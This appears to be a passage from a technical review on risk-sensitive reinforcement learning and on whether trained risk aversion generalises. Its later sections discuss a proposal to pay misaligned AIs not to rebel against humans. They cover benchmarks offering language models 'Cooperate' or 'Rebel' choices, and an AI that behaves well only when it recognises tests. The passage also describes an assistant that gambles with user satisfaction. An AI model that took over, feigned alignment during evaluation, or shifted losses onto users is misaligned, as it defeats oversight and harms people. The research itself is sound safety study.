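Luo and Delage leave the returns alone and change how the program estimates the gradient. CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all levels below α, so one can write it as

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α + ω · (average of VaR_β for β between 0 and α)

for any weight ω between 0 and 1 without changing its value. The second term is useful because quantiles have a valid step-by-step recursion, as Hau and colleagues showed. A second network can therefore learn every quantile of the future return from every observed move, including moves in good episodes. As the agent acts, the program tracks which quantile it is heading for and reinforces actions that do better than the network predicted.

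For simplicity, they consider only policies that depend on the current state. They prove that the best such policy for a quantile is optimal for the update when the network already holds that policy's quantiles. Whether training reaches that policy from other starting points is an open question. If ω shrinks to zero during training, the method becomes the standard CVaR gradient and has the same convergence properties.

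Luo and Delage ran ten seeds on a maze, a lunar lander and a pendulum, with only 20 episodes per update. In the maze, at α = 0.1, the standard gradient failed. Return capping earned high returns but did not reach the cautious path in every run, whereas the quantile method did so quickly. On the lander, at α = 0.2, only the quantile method almost always landed on the side without a noisy bonus. It also had the highest CVaR on both the lander and the pendulum.

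The maze comparison may understate how well return capping performs. Luo and Delage note that the method requires the optimal policy's quantile, which they had for this maze. Mead and colleagues had found that using that quantile as the minimum cap fails in mazes. In the lander task, the noisy bonus averages zero, so a risk-neutral agent loses nothing by landing on the quiet side. The task therefore tests whether an agent avoids noise, but not whether it gives up the right amount of average return to do so. Mead and colleagues added 70 points to the noisy side of their own lander for this reason.

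### Comparing every possible stopping time

Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, obtain a better gradient for optimal stopping problems. In these problems, the agent watches a process it cannot influence, such as a share price, and decides only when to stop, receiving a single reward at that moment. The agent has no running reward to remember because it collects nothing before stopping, and they prove that some static-optimal rule depends only on the time and the current state.

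Because the agent's choices don't affect the process, the program can calculate the payoff of every other stopping time on the same path. Suppose three stopping times have payoffs of 5, 20 and 2, the threshold is 10, and the agent stopped at the second. The standard estimator ignores this episode because 20 is above the threshold. The pathwise estimator assigns the three times shortfalls of 5, 0 and 8 and shifts probability towards the second. Training also starts at a risk level of 1 and lowers it gradually.

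They tested the method with α = 0.2 on options that have ten possible exercise dates and pay the amount by which the highest of several asset prices exceeds 100. The table shows the mean CVaR over ten runs for three of their 24 settings. A run has "collapsed" if the agent learned to exercise the option almost immediately.

| Assets and starting price | Standard gradient (collapsed runs) | Return capping | Quantile gradients | Pathwise |
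|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 assets at 90 | 14.45 (2 of 10) | 18.00 | 18.07 | 18.17 |
| 20 assets at 110 | 32.22 (3 of 10) | 41.62 | 41.89 | 41.97 |
| 200 assets at 110 | 81.39 (1 of 10) | 86.62 | 89.38 | 89.38 |

The pathwise method had the highest mean in all 24 settings, but its lead over the quantile-gradient method was mostly too small to matter. The difference reached p < 0.05 in 5 settings, before correction for the 24 comparisons. It reached p < 0.05 in all 12 settings tested at α = 0.05 with a smoothed quantile estimate. The quantile-gradient method took four to five times as long to train.

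The standard gradient's poor averages come almost entirely from the collapsed runs. With a starting price of 110, immediate exercise pays 10. If three runs earned 10, the other seven must have averaged about 41.7, which is close to the best method's result. As in the maze, a policy that exercises immediately gets stuck, because every episode returns the same amount and the gradient vanishes.

Jeong and Hong prove that, at a fixed risk level and under regularity conditions, their updates approach a stationary point as the number of updates and the batch size grow. They state that the theorem does not establish global optimality.

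### What more data would cure

More data reliably fixes only one cause of a missed optimum, which is too few episodes from the tail. To base each update on 400 tail episodes at α = 0.05, the program has to run 8,000. Rare disasters make the shortage worse. If a disaster occurs in 1 of every 1,000 episodes on average, about two thirds of all batches of 400 contain none, and the agent learns nothing about it from them. Larger batches fix this, but deliberately sampling difficult conditions does so with fewer episodes.

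Learning can settle on a policy that is not optimal, and more data of the same kind does not correct such a wrong fixed point. The greedy distributional rule has one even when every probability is exact. The lower peak at α = 0.8 and the plateau at −32 are features of the true CVaR, so even exact gradients lead learning to the peak and leave it on the plateau. Avoiding these outcomes requires changing the method, for example by using a different update rule, changing the risk level gradually or starting from several points.

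More data also cannot help a policy that lacks the memory it needs. Suppose the agent always reaches s1 with a running reward of either 0 or −40, each equally likely, and let α = 0.5. The best policy plays safe at 0 and gambles at −40, for a CVaR of −36. A policy that depends only on s1 scores −40 if it always plays safe and −44 if it always gambles, and no random mixture of the two beats −40. The agent can close this 4-point gap only if the designer adds the running reward to its inputs.

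Mead and colleagues include the reward collected so far as an input to their policies. Luo and Delage leave it out, as do Yu and colleagues. The maze experiments are a weak test of how much this omission harms performance, because the long path is the cautious choice from the start and an agent can follow it without remembering what it has collected.

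## Whether a trained attitude to risk holds in unfamiliar situations

Suppose an agent makes the choice its specified objective recommends in every training situation. Once deployed, it may face larger stakes, different odds or new limits on what it can spend. Its training record isn't enough to predict what it will do then, because many attitudes to risk are consistent with that record.

### Two attitudes that fit the same training

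A designer trains an agent on gambles with prizes from $0 to $100 and rewards the choices that maximise the average of the utility function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x).

This function ranks gambles exactly as the entropic risk measure with β = 0.01 per dollar does. Let v be a second function that equals u up to $100 and then continues in a straight line, with the slope that u has at that point:

v(x) = u(100) + 0.01e^(−1)(x − 100) for x above 100

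The two functions recommend the same choice on every gamble in the training range, but they can disagree above it.

| Choice | Agent with u | Agent with v |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for sure, or a 50% chance of $100 | takes the $40 | takes the $40 |
| $400 for sure, or a 50% chance of $1,000 | takes the $400 | gambles |
| A 51% chance of $394, or a 50% chance of $1 million | takes the first | takes the second |

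An agent with the function v is risk-averse about amounts below $100 and risk-neutral about amounts above it. Training on more gambles below $100 can't rule out v, since both functions fit all of them perfectly. Which attitude the agent learns depends on its architecture, its learning rule and what it had learned before this training.

The problem can also arise when the stakes are smaller. In the two-state example, every entropic agent with β above 0.0156 takes a2. If the possible loss under a1 falls from 50 to 5, an agent with β = 0.02 switches to a1, while one with β = 0.5 still takes a2.

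*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) draws the general distinction. The *base objective* is the one that the training process uses to select a program. The *behavioural objective* is the one that the program's choices appear to optimise, which the paper suggests defining as whatever a perfect method of inferring objectives from behaviour would recover. A *mesa-objective* is a goal that the program itself represents and searches for ways to achieve. In the table, both agents have the same base objective but different behavioural objectives, whether or not either program represents a goal. Inferring a risk measure from choices is difficult, and even a perfect method couldn't separate u from v using only gambles below $100.

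### Attitudes that come from a limited budget

An agent can also show an attitude to risk that nobody put into its reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that maximises its average total reward but has a limited budget b. Each reward raises or lowers the budget, and if the budget reaches zero, the process stops. The agent can therefore never lose more than it has, so a reward R is worth max(−b, R) to it. Its value with budget b at step t is

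v_t(b) = E[ max(−b, R) ] + Σ p(b′) v_{t+1}(b′),

where the sum runs over positive budgets b′ at the next step. The first term makes large losses cheap for the agent, which encourages risky actions. The second term is lost if the budget runs out, which encourages caution.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The budget is now 10, and the assistant can choose among three kinds of answer.

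| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request for more detail | 1 for sure | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

In the last round, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. The possible loss of 100 counts as only 10 for the assistant, and the user bears the rest.

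With 1,000 rounds left, the same assistant becomes cautious. A very detailed answer would end the conversation with probability 0.05, an expected loss of about 350 of the roughly 7,000 future points. The assistant does better by first making 11 vague requests, which raise its budget to 21, enough to survive one dissatisfied reaction. Making these requests instead of giving moderate answers loses about 66 points.

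Jarne Ornia and colleagues find both shifts in their theoretical and numerical results, and the direction depends on the agent's budget and the time left. They call an agent risk-seeking if it ranks actions by their good outcomes alone, which differs from the usual definition in utility theory. Under either definition, a designer who tests the assistant only with ample budgets sees a risk-neutral agent, and may not see it gamble until its budget is nearly gone.

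### Why the stakes might be astronomical

The most demanding test of a trained attitude to risk comes from a proposal for AI systems with the wrong goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) suggests training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, such as money and computing power, so that a small payment is enough to prevent a rebellion. In the paper's example, an AI that is risk-neutral in resources wants only to make paperclips and believes that it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it rebelling.

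They recommend the utility function u above, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that a rebellion succeeds and q its estimate of the chance that humans pay what they promise. Because u never exceeds 1, rebellion is worth at most p, however large the prize. A payment x is worth q(1 − e^(−βx)), so the AI cooperates if

x > −(1/β) ln(1 − p/q).

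With β = 0.01, p = 0.5 and q = 0.51, the payment is about $394, which Thornley and MacAskill convert to a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid (q = 0.9), about $81 would be enough. No payment is enough if q is below p, so the proposal doesn't cover an AI that is almost certain to win.

A wide range of β values is acceptable, but β can be too low or too high. Lowering β to 0.000001 raises the payment to $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable system. If β is too high, the AI would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than accept a 51% chance of $394.

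This kind of risk aversion is diminishing marginal utility, and the proposal relies on a utility function that levels off. CVaR would not have the same effect, because it scales with the stakes. If rebellion wins a prize W with probability p = 0.5 and cooperation earns a payment x with probability q = 0.51, both options leave the AI with nothing about half the time. At any risk level α up to 0.49, both therefore have a CVaR of zero, whatever the payment. At α = 0.7, the CVaR is 0.2W/0.7 for rebellion and 0.21x/0.7 for cooperation, so the payment would have to exceed about 95% of the prize for cooperation to score higher.

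Thornley and MacAskill want developers to use real money in training, because a capable AI might recognise fake offers. Using real money means the training gambles have to be small, and nobody can safely offer a real chance of taking over the world. The proposal therefore depends on the AI learning something like u rather than something like v from small gambles.

### Training on $100 and testing at astronomical stakes

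*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark that measures whether risk aversion learned at low stakes holds at much higher ones. Training uses only gambles with prizes up to $100. The tests go up to $1 million, then $10 million, and finally to sums so large that the prompt tells the model to treat them as quantities of resources. The largest test stakes are 98 orders of magnitude above the training stakes.

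Each test question offers a choice between "Cooperate", which has a higher probability of a moderate gain, and "Rebel", which has a lower probability of a much larger gain. The target is CARA with β = 0.01 per dollar. The main model is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training at low stakes | Rate of choosing Cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
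| Tie training, which adds questions with equally good options | about 70% |
| Preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

A separate model trained to score answers scored risk-averse reasoning higher than the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, although judging a pair is easier than producing the right answer. Similar effects appeared in Qwen models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and in Gemma and Llama models. The conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different rates: 65% for fine-tuning, 67% for tie training and 46% for preference optimisation. According to the abstract, activation steering performed poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama, so the steering result is the least settled of the four.

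The rise from 2% to 70% is strong evidence that the models didn't learn an attitude to risk that applies only up to $100. But 70% is far too low to serve as a safeguard. An agent that took the safe option with probability 0.7 in each of ten independent situations would take the risky one at least once with probability 97%. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models don't choose safely often enough for developers to rely on them.

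A correct answer also doesn't show that the model has learned u. In one medium-stakes question, the model has $70,000 in the bank. The first option loses all of it with probability 0.14 and otherwise gains $28,000. The second loses all of it with probability 0.22 and otherwise gains $890,000. The CARA agent picks the first, although the second yields about $665,000 more on average. At these stakes, the exponential gives the loss so much weight that the agent values both options at almost −$70,000 and prefers the first by about $45. A model that simply picked the smaller chance of losing everything would give the same answer. The benchmark has separate questions to detect models that are too cautious.

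The models are small by 2026 standards. Every question in the benchmark is a single hypothetical choice with the odds written out, so the benchmark doesn't test consistency over time. CARA agents keep to their plans, but nobody has checked whether these models do.

### Changing the form of the question

A model can also fail because the question looks different, even if the stakes stay the same. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark's questions in five ways. One version replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely", another made the model act through a software tool, and a third removed the list of options and asked the model to divide a budget freely.

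The researchers also tried a different training method. They wrote a short first-person "constitution", with statements such as "I am risk-averse", and gave it to one copy of the model as a standing instruction. A second copy, without the constitution, answered open-ended questions about decisions with uncertain outcomes, and training moved its answers towards those to which the first copy assigned high probability. The second copy's training included no menus of options with numerical odds.

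On the four rebuilt tests of risk aversion, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained on the original question format were correct 46% to 57% of the time. When a question had no menu of options, these models often answered in the template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble. Good scores on the original benchmark therefore depend partly on its format.

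The advantage did not extend to two Gemma models, where the older methods did as well or better. The larger character-trained Gemma was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. The Qwen figures also come from the best of twelve constitutions, so a designer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

One side effect was a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues measured with a questionnaire on all four models. This could matter for the proposal, because humans may need years to judge whether an AI's safety research was good. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that if payment comes after five years, a $394 payment would have to rise to about $633 for an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year. At 50% a year, it would have to rise to about $3,000.

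### What ordinary post-training does

Companies already change their language models' attitudes to risk, usually without meaning to, when they take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to be helpful and harmless. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that this training makes them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk, and the caution persisted when they changed the prompts. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) finds that standard utility functions describe the choices of models tuned to follow instructions better than those of untuned models or models tuned on human preferences. It also finds that further training changes risk preferences more reliably than prompting does.

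Some newer models are less cautious than their predecessors, however. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and estimated the sure amount each model valued as highly as the gamble. For OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, because the sure amounts vary in whole tokens and a risk-neutral model that accepts a sure 10 switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10. They think newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value.

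The exception among the frontier models tested is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which is more risk-averse and responds more to context. Its estimate changed by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the questions came together or separately, while the estimates for the other three models in that test didn't change. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

These findings are compatible with those of Ouyang and colleagues, since successive generations differ in much more than their safety training. Together they suggest that the direction of the change depends on the developer's methods. They also count against the hope that models will become risk-averse simply by becoming more capable. This matters because Thornley and MacAskill think a risk-neutral AI would be too expensive to pay off. But the choices involve tokens and even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues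 warn that answers to such questions may not predict what a model does as an agent.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on steering a drone, assigning priorities to patients and dividing an investment portfolio. In each task, the models first reported how dangerous the situation was and then chose an action, so that misjudging the danger would not be mistaken for willingness to take risks. Five of the six kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

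With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated only weakly with the others (0.33, p = 0.47). The perfect ranking among the remaining five is weaker evidence because Grok 4 was excluded after the results were in. Even a stable ranking would only show a designer which of two models is more cautious, not whether either is cautious enough for a new task.

### Whether a capable system would reason its way out

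Even an AI that has learned u might not keep it. Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe seems to be a mistake, and an AI clever enough to notice might correct it.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that such an agent has no inconsistency to correct. It maximises expected utility, so no series of trades that it would accept one by one can leave it worse off for certain. The argument that risks average out over many repetitions does not apply to it either, because the entropic measure of independent gambles is the sum of their separate scores. Facing the table's first choice 100 times, an agent with u values the coin tosses at about $3,800 in total and still prefers the sure $4,000.

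CVaR doesn't have this protection, as Lim and Malik's task with three successive choices showed.

The reply works for u but not for v. An agent with v also maximises expected utility and also takes $40 over one coin toss for $100. But when it considers all 100 choices together, it prefers to gamble every time, because the totals are far above $100, where v is a straight line. Its attitude to risk is the same as before, but applied to a larger sum. Thornley and MacAskill also accept that real systems can only approximate CARA, and that an approximation may be vulnerable to arguments that don't work against CARA itself.

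The case they take most seriously is an AI that understands its training and already wants vast resources. Such an AI would choose like a CARA agent in every test and rebel only when it had a real chance of success. They argue that risk aversion is simple enough for training to instil it before an AI understands enough to pretend. As suggestive evidence, they cite an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse.

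## How to detect that an agent optimises a different risk objective

The hardest case to detect is an agent that recognises its tests and behaves well only during them. Most of the mismatches in earlier sections are easier to find, because they come from the algorithm or its training and affect the agent's behaviour everywhere. The least demanding test for them requires only a simulator. More informative tests require a problem with a known solution, control over the choices the agent faces, access to the agent's own forecasts of its risk, or a model of how it decides.

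### Comparing the claimed value with realised risk

The designer runs the finished policy for n episodes, records the returns X₁, …, Xₙ and estimates its realised risk by

Ĉ = q̂ − (1/(αn)) Σ (q̂ − Xᵢ)₊,

where q̂ is the α-quantile of the recorded returns. This is the threshold formula applied to the sample, and it gives the average of the worst αn returns. Subtracting Ĉ from the value that the algorithm reports gives an estimate of the evaluation gap. If the true quantile q is unique, the standard error of Ĉ is approximately

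√( Var[(q − X)₊] / n ) / α.

For plan a1 in the two-state example at α = 0.5, the quantile is 10, so the shortfall is 60 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise. The shortfall's standard deviation is 24, so the CVaR estimate from n episodes has a standard error of 24/(α√n) = 48/√n, or about 1.5 with 1,000 episodes. At this risk level, a program that uses the risk-level recursion can return a1 and report a value of 4. The plan's true CVaR is −14, so the reported value is 18 too high, or about 12 standard errors. Even 100 episodes would be enough to detect the difference. Godbout and Durand proved that an exact solution of this recursion never undervalues a policy, so a reported value clearly below the estimated CVaR would point to a bug or a badly fitted network.

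The error formula fails for the same plan at α = 0.7. Exactly 70% of episodes return 10 or less, so every number from 10 to 100 is a valid quantile. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 and is about 0.7 too high on average. A designer who doesn't know the true distribution can't tell in advance whether the quantile is unique, so it is safer to repeat the whole test several times and measure how much the estimates vary.

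Small risk levels make the test expensive because only αn episodes enter the average. If the shortfalls in the worst fraction α have mean m and standard deviation s, the standard error is

√( (s² + (1 − α)m²) / (αn) ).

If the shortfalls are similar, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.005 requires at least 100 times as many episodes for the same precision.

Rare disasters are worse, because they can make a wrong estimate look exact. Suppose a policy returns 0 except for a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 5,000. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −50. In about 61% of tests with 1,000 episodes, the disaster never happens, so the estimate and its sample standard error are both 0. The true standard error is about 71, and reducing it to 5 would take 200,000 episodes. A designer who knows the largest possible loss can still bound the CVaR. After 1,000 episodes without a disaster, its probability could be as high as 0.3%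 (at 95% confidence), which would mean a CVaR of −300. She can also sample dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for this.

Tests run in a learned simulator can also miss risk. Some methods learn a model of the environment that gives every policy the right average return, which is enough for planning to maximise that average. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state, two actions and γ = 0.5. Choosing the second action at every step produces returns spread evenly between −2 and 2, but a model in which the return is always 0 has the same average. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1.8, while a test inside the model would give 0.

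Kastner and colleagues prove that planning in such models is reliably optimal only for objectives that depend on the mean return alone. A model that matched the whole distribution of returns for every policy would work for any risk measure, but they consider it intractable to learn. Their practical version matches selected statistics of the distribution, and these determine which risk measures the model can be used for. An audit of realised risk should therefore use the real environment, or a simulator whose spread of returns has been checked against the real environment's.

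If the designer specified a nested objective, the test needs a simulator that can restart from any state, as in Zhang and Godin's check on their hedging agents.

Simulation can't reveal that a better policy exists, so the greedy distributional rule passes this test in the two-state example at α = 0.7 even though it picks the worse plan.

### Comparing the policy with a known optimum

On a small problem with known probabilities, the designer can compute the best achievable value and see how far the agent falls short. The three-action example of Hau and colleagues has only three deterministic policies, so Godbout and Durand computed the static CVaR of each one at every risk level. With the payoffs given earlier, the values at three levels are:

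| Action in s1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −200 | 0 | 133 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| a3 | −100 | 50 | 100 |

An agent that always takes a2 and reports a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5 passes the simulation test, but the table shows that its CVaR is 50 worse than the optimum. The same agent is optimal at α = 0.25, so the comparison has to use the risk level the designer specified.

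When a problem has too many policies to list, Bäuerle and Ott's method finds the optimum. The reference policy must be allowed to depend on the reward accumulated so far. In the earlier problem where the agent reaches s1 with either 0 or −40, a designer who searched only memoryless policies would wrongly conclude that always playing safe is optimal.

Researchers have run this test on trained agents, but only in small environments, such as the 20-cell map of Muni and colleagues and the four-state problems of Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin. Success at this size shows that the update rule is sound, but not that it works with a neural network and a million states.

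In large problems, a designer can prove that an agent is suboptimal without an exact solution by finding any policy that does better. For instance, Zhang and Godin's static hedgers for milder risk levels beat the one trained at α = 0.01 on the latter's own risk measure, which showed that its training had failed. Beating every rival is weaker evidence that an agent is optimal, because the best policy may still be much better.

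### Offering diagnostic choices

Comparing a policy with an optimum shows that the policy is wrong, but not which objective it optimises. To identify the objective, the designer needs choices where the candidate objectives have different optimal actions. In s1 at α = 0.7, an agent that maximises static CVaR takes a2 and an agent that maximises nested CVaR takes a1, so this choice distinguishes them. The margins are wide (10 points under the static objective and 8.4 under the nested one), so small errors in the learned values wouldn't change either agent's choice.

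A risk-neutral agent would also take a1, as would a naive agent that planned a2 and then re-optimised. Three more choices distinguish these agents. In the first two, the agent chooses at the start between entering the two-state problem and taking a sure payment, which is 1 in the first choice and 5 in the second. In the third, it accepts or declines a single gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 40 otherwise. All the agents below except the risk-neutral one use α = 0.7.

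| Agent | Offered 1 or entry | Offered 5 or entry | Single gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, precommitted | enters, takes a2 | takes the 5 | declines |
| Static, naive | enters, takes a1 | takes the 5 | declines |
| Greedy distributional | takes the 1 | takes the 5 | declines |
| Nested | enters, takes a1 | enters, takes a1 | declines |
| Risk-neutral | enters, takes a1 | enters, takes a1 | accepts |

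Every row is different. The greedy agent does not enter even when the alternative is worth only 1, because it expects to gamble in s1 and values that plan at −7.14. The naive agent enters because it expects 2.86 from a2, but then gambles.

These questions work only if the risk level is right, because a static agent with α = 0.85 would give the same answers as the nested agent with α = 0.7. The designer can tell these two apart by changing *when* the agent learns the outcome. She first removes a2, so that the agent has nothing to decide in s1, and offers a choice between 5 and entry. She then offers a choice between 5 and a single draw that returns −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. Entry and the single draw have the same distribution of returns, so a static agent must treat them alike. The nested agent chooses entry, which it values at 11.2, but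 refuses the single draw, which it values at −7.14.

The two-choice problem from Coache and colleagues, described in the first section, leaves more room for error in the nested agent's risk level, because that agent goes up twice at every level up to 0.3. A static agent with α = 0.1 plans to go up and then down.

Checking whether an agent's choices depend on past rewards can also help distinguish a static objective from a nested one. In the problem where the agent reaches s1 with 0 or −40, a static agent with α = 0.5 gambles only when it has −40, while a nested agent with the same α declines the gamble in both cases.

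These diagnostic questions are hard to apply to a trained network, because a network trained in one environment may not make meaningful choices in another. Retraining the same code on the diagnostic problem tests the algorithm, while building the diagnostic choice into the original environment tests the particular network. Lim and Malik tested the algorithm, using a task with three successive choices. RiskAverseOOD can't distinguish static from nested objectives because each of its questions has only one step.

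### Why a re-planning test can fail the right agent

Checking an agent's next action partway through an episode can give the wrong answer about whether the agent maximises a static risk objective. Suppose the test applies the specified risk measure to the rewards still to come and passes the agent if its next action scores best. In s1 at α = 0.7, a1 scores best. The precommitted agent takes a2 and fails, although it is the only agent in the last table that maximises the specified static objective. The other four would all take a1 in s1, so they pass.

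The re-planning test detects a conflict between the first plan and a later evaluation. A designer needs to know about such a conflict if an operator or another program may take over midway, but the conflict isn't evidence that the agent optimised the wrong objective.

A fair test of a precommitted agent must score its next action by the expected shortfall below the threshold the agent has carried forward. By that standard a2 is the better action in s1, so the agent passes. For a nested agent, the test must use the nested value of the remaining return at later steps. Plain CVaR of the remaining return is correct only when one uncertain step is left, as in s1.

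### Scoring the agent's risk forecasts

Many agents predict their own risk in each state they visit. A bank's hedging program, for instance, may forecast a quantile and a CVaR every day from prices that never repeat exactly. The designer has only one outcome for each forecast, so she can't estimate CVaR separately for each situation. She can still backtest all the forecasts together, using a scoring function whose average penalty is lowest when the forecasts equal the true values.

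CVaR alone has no scoring function whose average penalty is lowest when the forecast is correct. At α = 0.5, a sure return of 0 has a CVaR of 0, and so does a gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.25 and wins 10 otherwise. If such a function existed, a forecast of 0 would have the lowest average penalty for both. It would then also have the lowest average penalty when a fair coin decides between them, because that penalty is the mean of the other two. But the CVaR of the coin-toss version is −2.5.

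The forecaster therefore has to report the quantile q along with the CVaR c, and the score has to depend on the accuracy of both. The squared difference between c and q − (q − x)₊/α, where x is the outcome, fails as a score because a forecaster can reduce it by reporting a q that is far too low, even though the second quantity averages to the CVaR when q is correct. For plan a1 at α = 0.5, reporting −50 for both numbers makes the difference zero in every episode, while the true forecast, a quantile of 10 and a CVaR of −14, has an average penalty of 2,304.

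One score that works, with lower values better and any constant k > 0 to set the scale, is

S(q, c; x) = e^(c/k) · ( c − k − q + (q − x)₊/α ).

For any fixed q, the best c is the average of q − (q − X)₊/α. With that c, the average score is −k·e^(c/k), which falls as c rises, so the forecaster does best with the q that maximises c. By the threshold formula, that q is the quantile and the maximum c is the CVaR.

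With k = 20, the true forecast for plan a1 scores −9.9 on average. A forecast with the right quantile but the recursion's value of 4 as its CVaR scores −2.4. The difference of 7.5 has a standard error of 1.1 after 1,000 episodes, so the backtest clearly rejects the inflated CVaR. The backtest needs a rival forecast for comparison, because a score alone doesn't show whether a forecast is good enough.

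Coache and colleagues use scoring functions as training losses, but an independent check needs fresh episodes, because a network can fit the episodes it trained on and still forecast badly on new ones. Backtesting a nested agent can also miss errors, because the agent's one-step forecast concerns the next reward plus the *estimated* value of the next state. The agent can therefore forecast each step accurately while errors from later states accumulate in the total.

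A backtest evaluates predictions and not choices. The greedy agent forecasts the CVaR of its inferior plan correctly and passes.

### Inferring the risk measure from behaviour

Sometimes the designer has only a record of what the agent did. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from this record the reward function that explains it, usually assuming that the agent maximises an average. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) infer a coherent risk measure as well, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. Every coherent measure is a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions, as the reweighting formula shows for CVaR, so finding the measure means finding this set.

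For single decisions with known costs, their algorithm starts with all possible distributions. After each observed choice, it solves a linear program for the highest average cost compatible with that choice being optimal, then discards every distribution with a higher average cost. The true set always stays inside the estimate, so the estimate errs towards too much risk aversion. In a simulated control problem with three possible disturbances, the estimate came close to the true set after about 20 observed choices.

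Singh and colleagues prove that, if costs are strictly convex and there are enough observations across all states, the final set predicts the agent's action in every state. The final set may still be larger than the true set, since a larger set may imply the same actions. For decisions over several steps, they instead fit the costs and the risk measure by maximum likelihood, which guarantees neither correct predictions nor that the estimate contains the true set.

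The researchers tested the multi-step version on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant followed an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car held its course, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They had about a minute to practise. The researchers used the second minute of driving as training data and predicted the third in 51 segments.

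The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the lead car better than a risk-neutral model for all ten people, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% smaller. It predicted relative speed better for nine of the ten. The improvement was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. The model fit this driver's choices with a probability of braking between 0.5 and 0.85, instead of the true 0.3. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back, the two models did equally well.

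The models predicted a minute of data they hadn't seen, so the gains aren't just the result of a more flexible model fitting its own data. But nobody knows the drivers' true risk measures, so the study can't show that the model recovered them. Because the probabilities were hidden, a driver may also leave a large gap either because she dislikes risk or because two minutes of experience have convinced her that the lead car brakes often.

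Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a model closer to human psychology. Their agent compares each outcome with a reference point y₀ and values it, apart from a small smoothing term, as

v(y) = k₊(y − y₀)^ζ₊ above y₀, and v(y) = −k₋(y₀ − y)^ζ₋ below it.

With exponents below 1, the agent avoids risk among gains and seeks it among losses, as people tend to do in one-off experiments. No CVaR level describes such an agent, because CVaR never values a gamble above its average. The method repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's choices resemble the observed ones. Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrate it on a grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's price and travel-time data. Singh and colleagues object that the method fixes the form of the utility function and risk measure in advance, and that every adjustment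 requires solving the agent's whole decision problem again.

### Different goals behind the same choices

Even unlimited data may not be enough to identify what an agent is optimising. Suppose an agent in s1 can take a sure amount or a gamble that loses 50 with probability p, where p is at most one half, and wins 100 otherwise. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 values the gamble at 100 − 300p. So does a risk-neutral agent that treats the loss as −200 instead of −50, and so does a risk-neutral agent that has the right rewards but believes the loss is twice as likely as it is. These three agents make identical choices, whatever sure amount the designer offers.

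A designer who controls the odds can distinguish the CVaR agent from the agent with the exaggerated loss. At p = 0.6, the CVaR agent values the gamble at −50 and the other agent values it at −80, so if the alternative is a sure loss of 60, the CVaR agent gambles and the other agent takes the sure loss. The agent with the wrong beliefs is harder to identify, because CVaR at α = 0.5 also doubles the probability of the worst outcomes.

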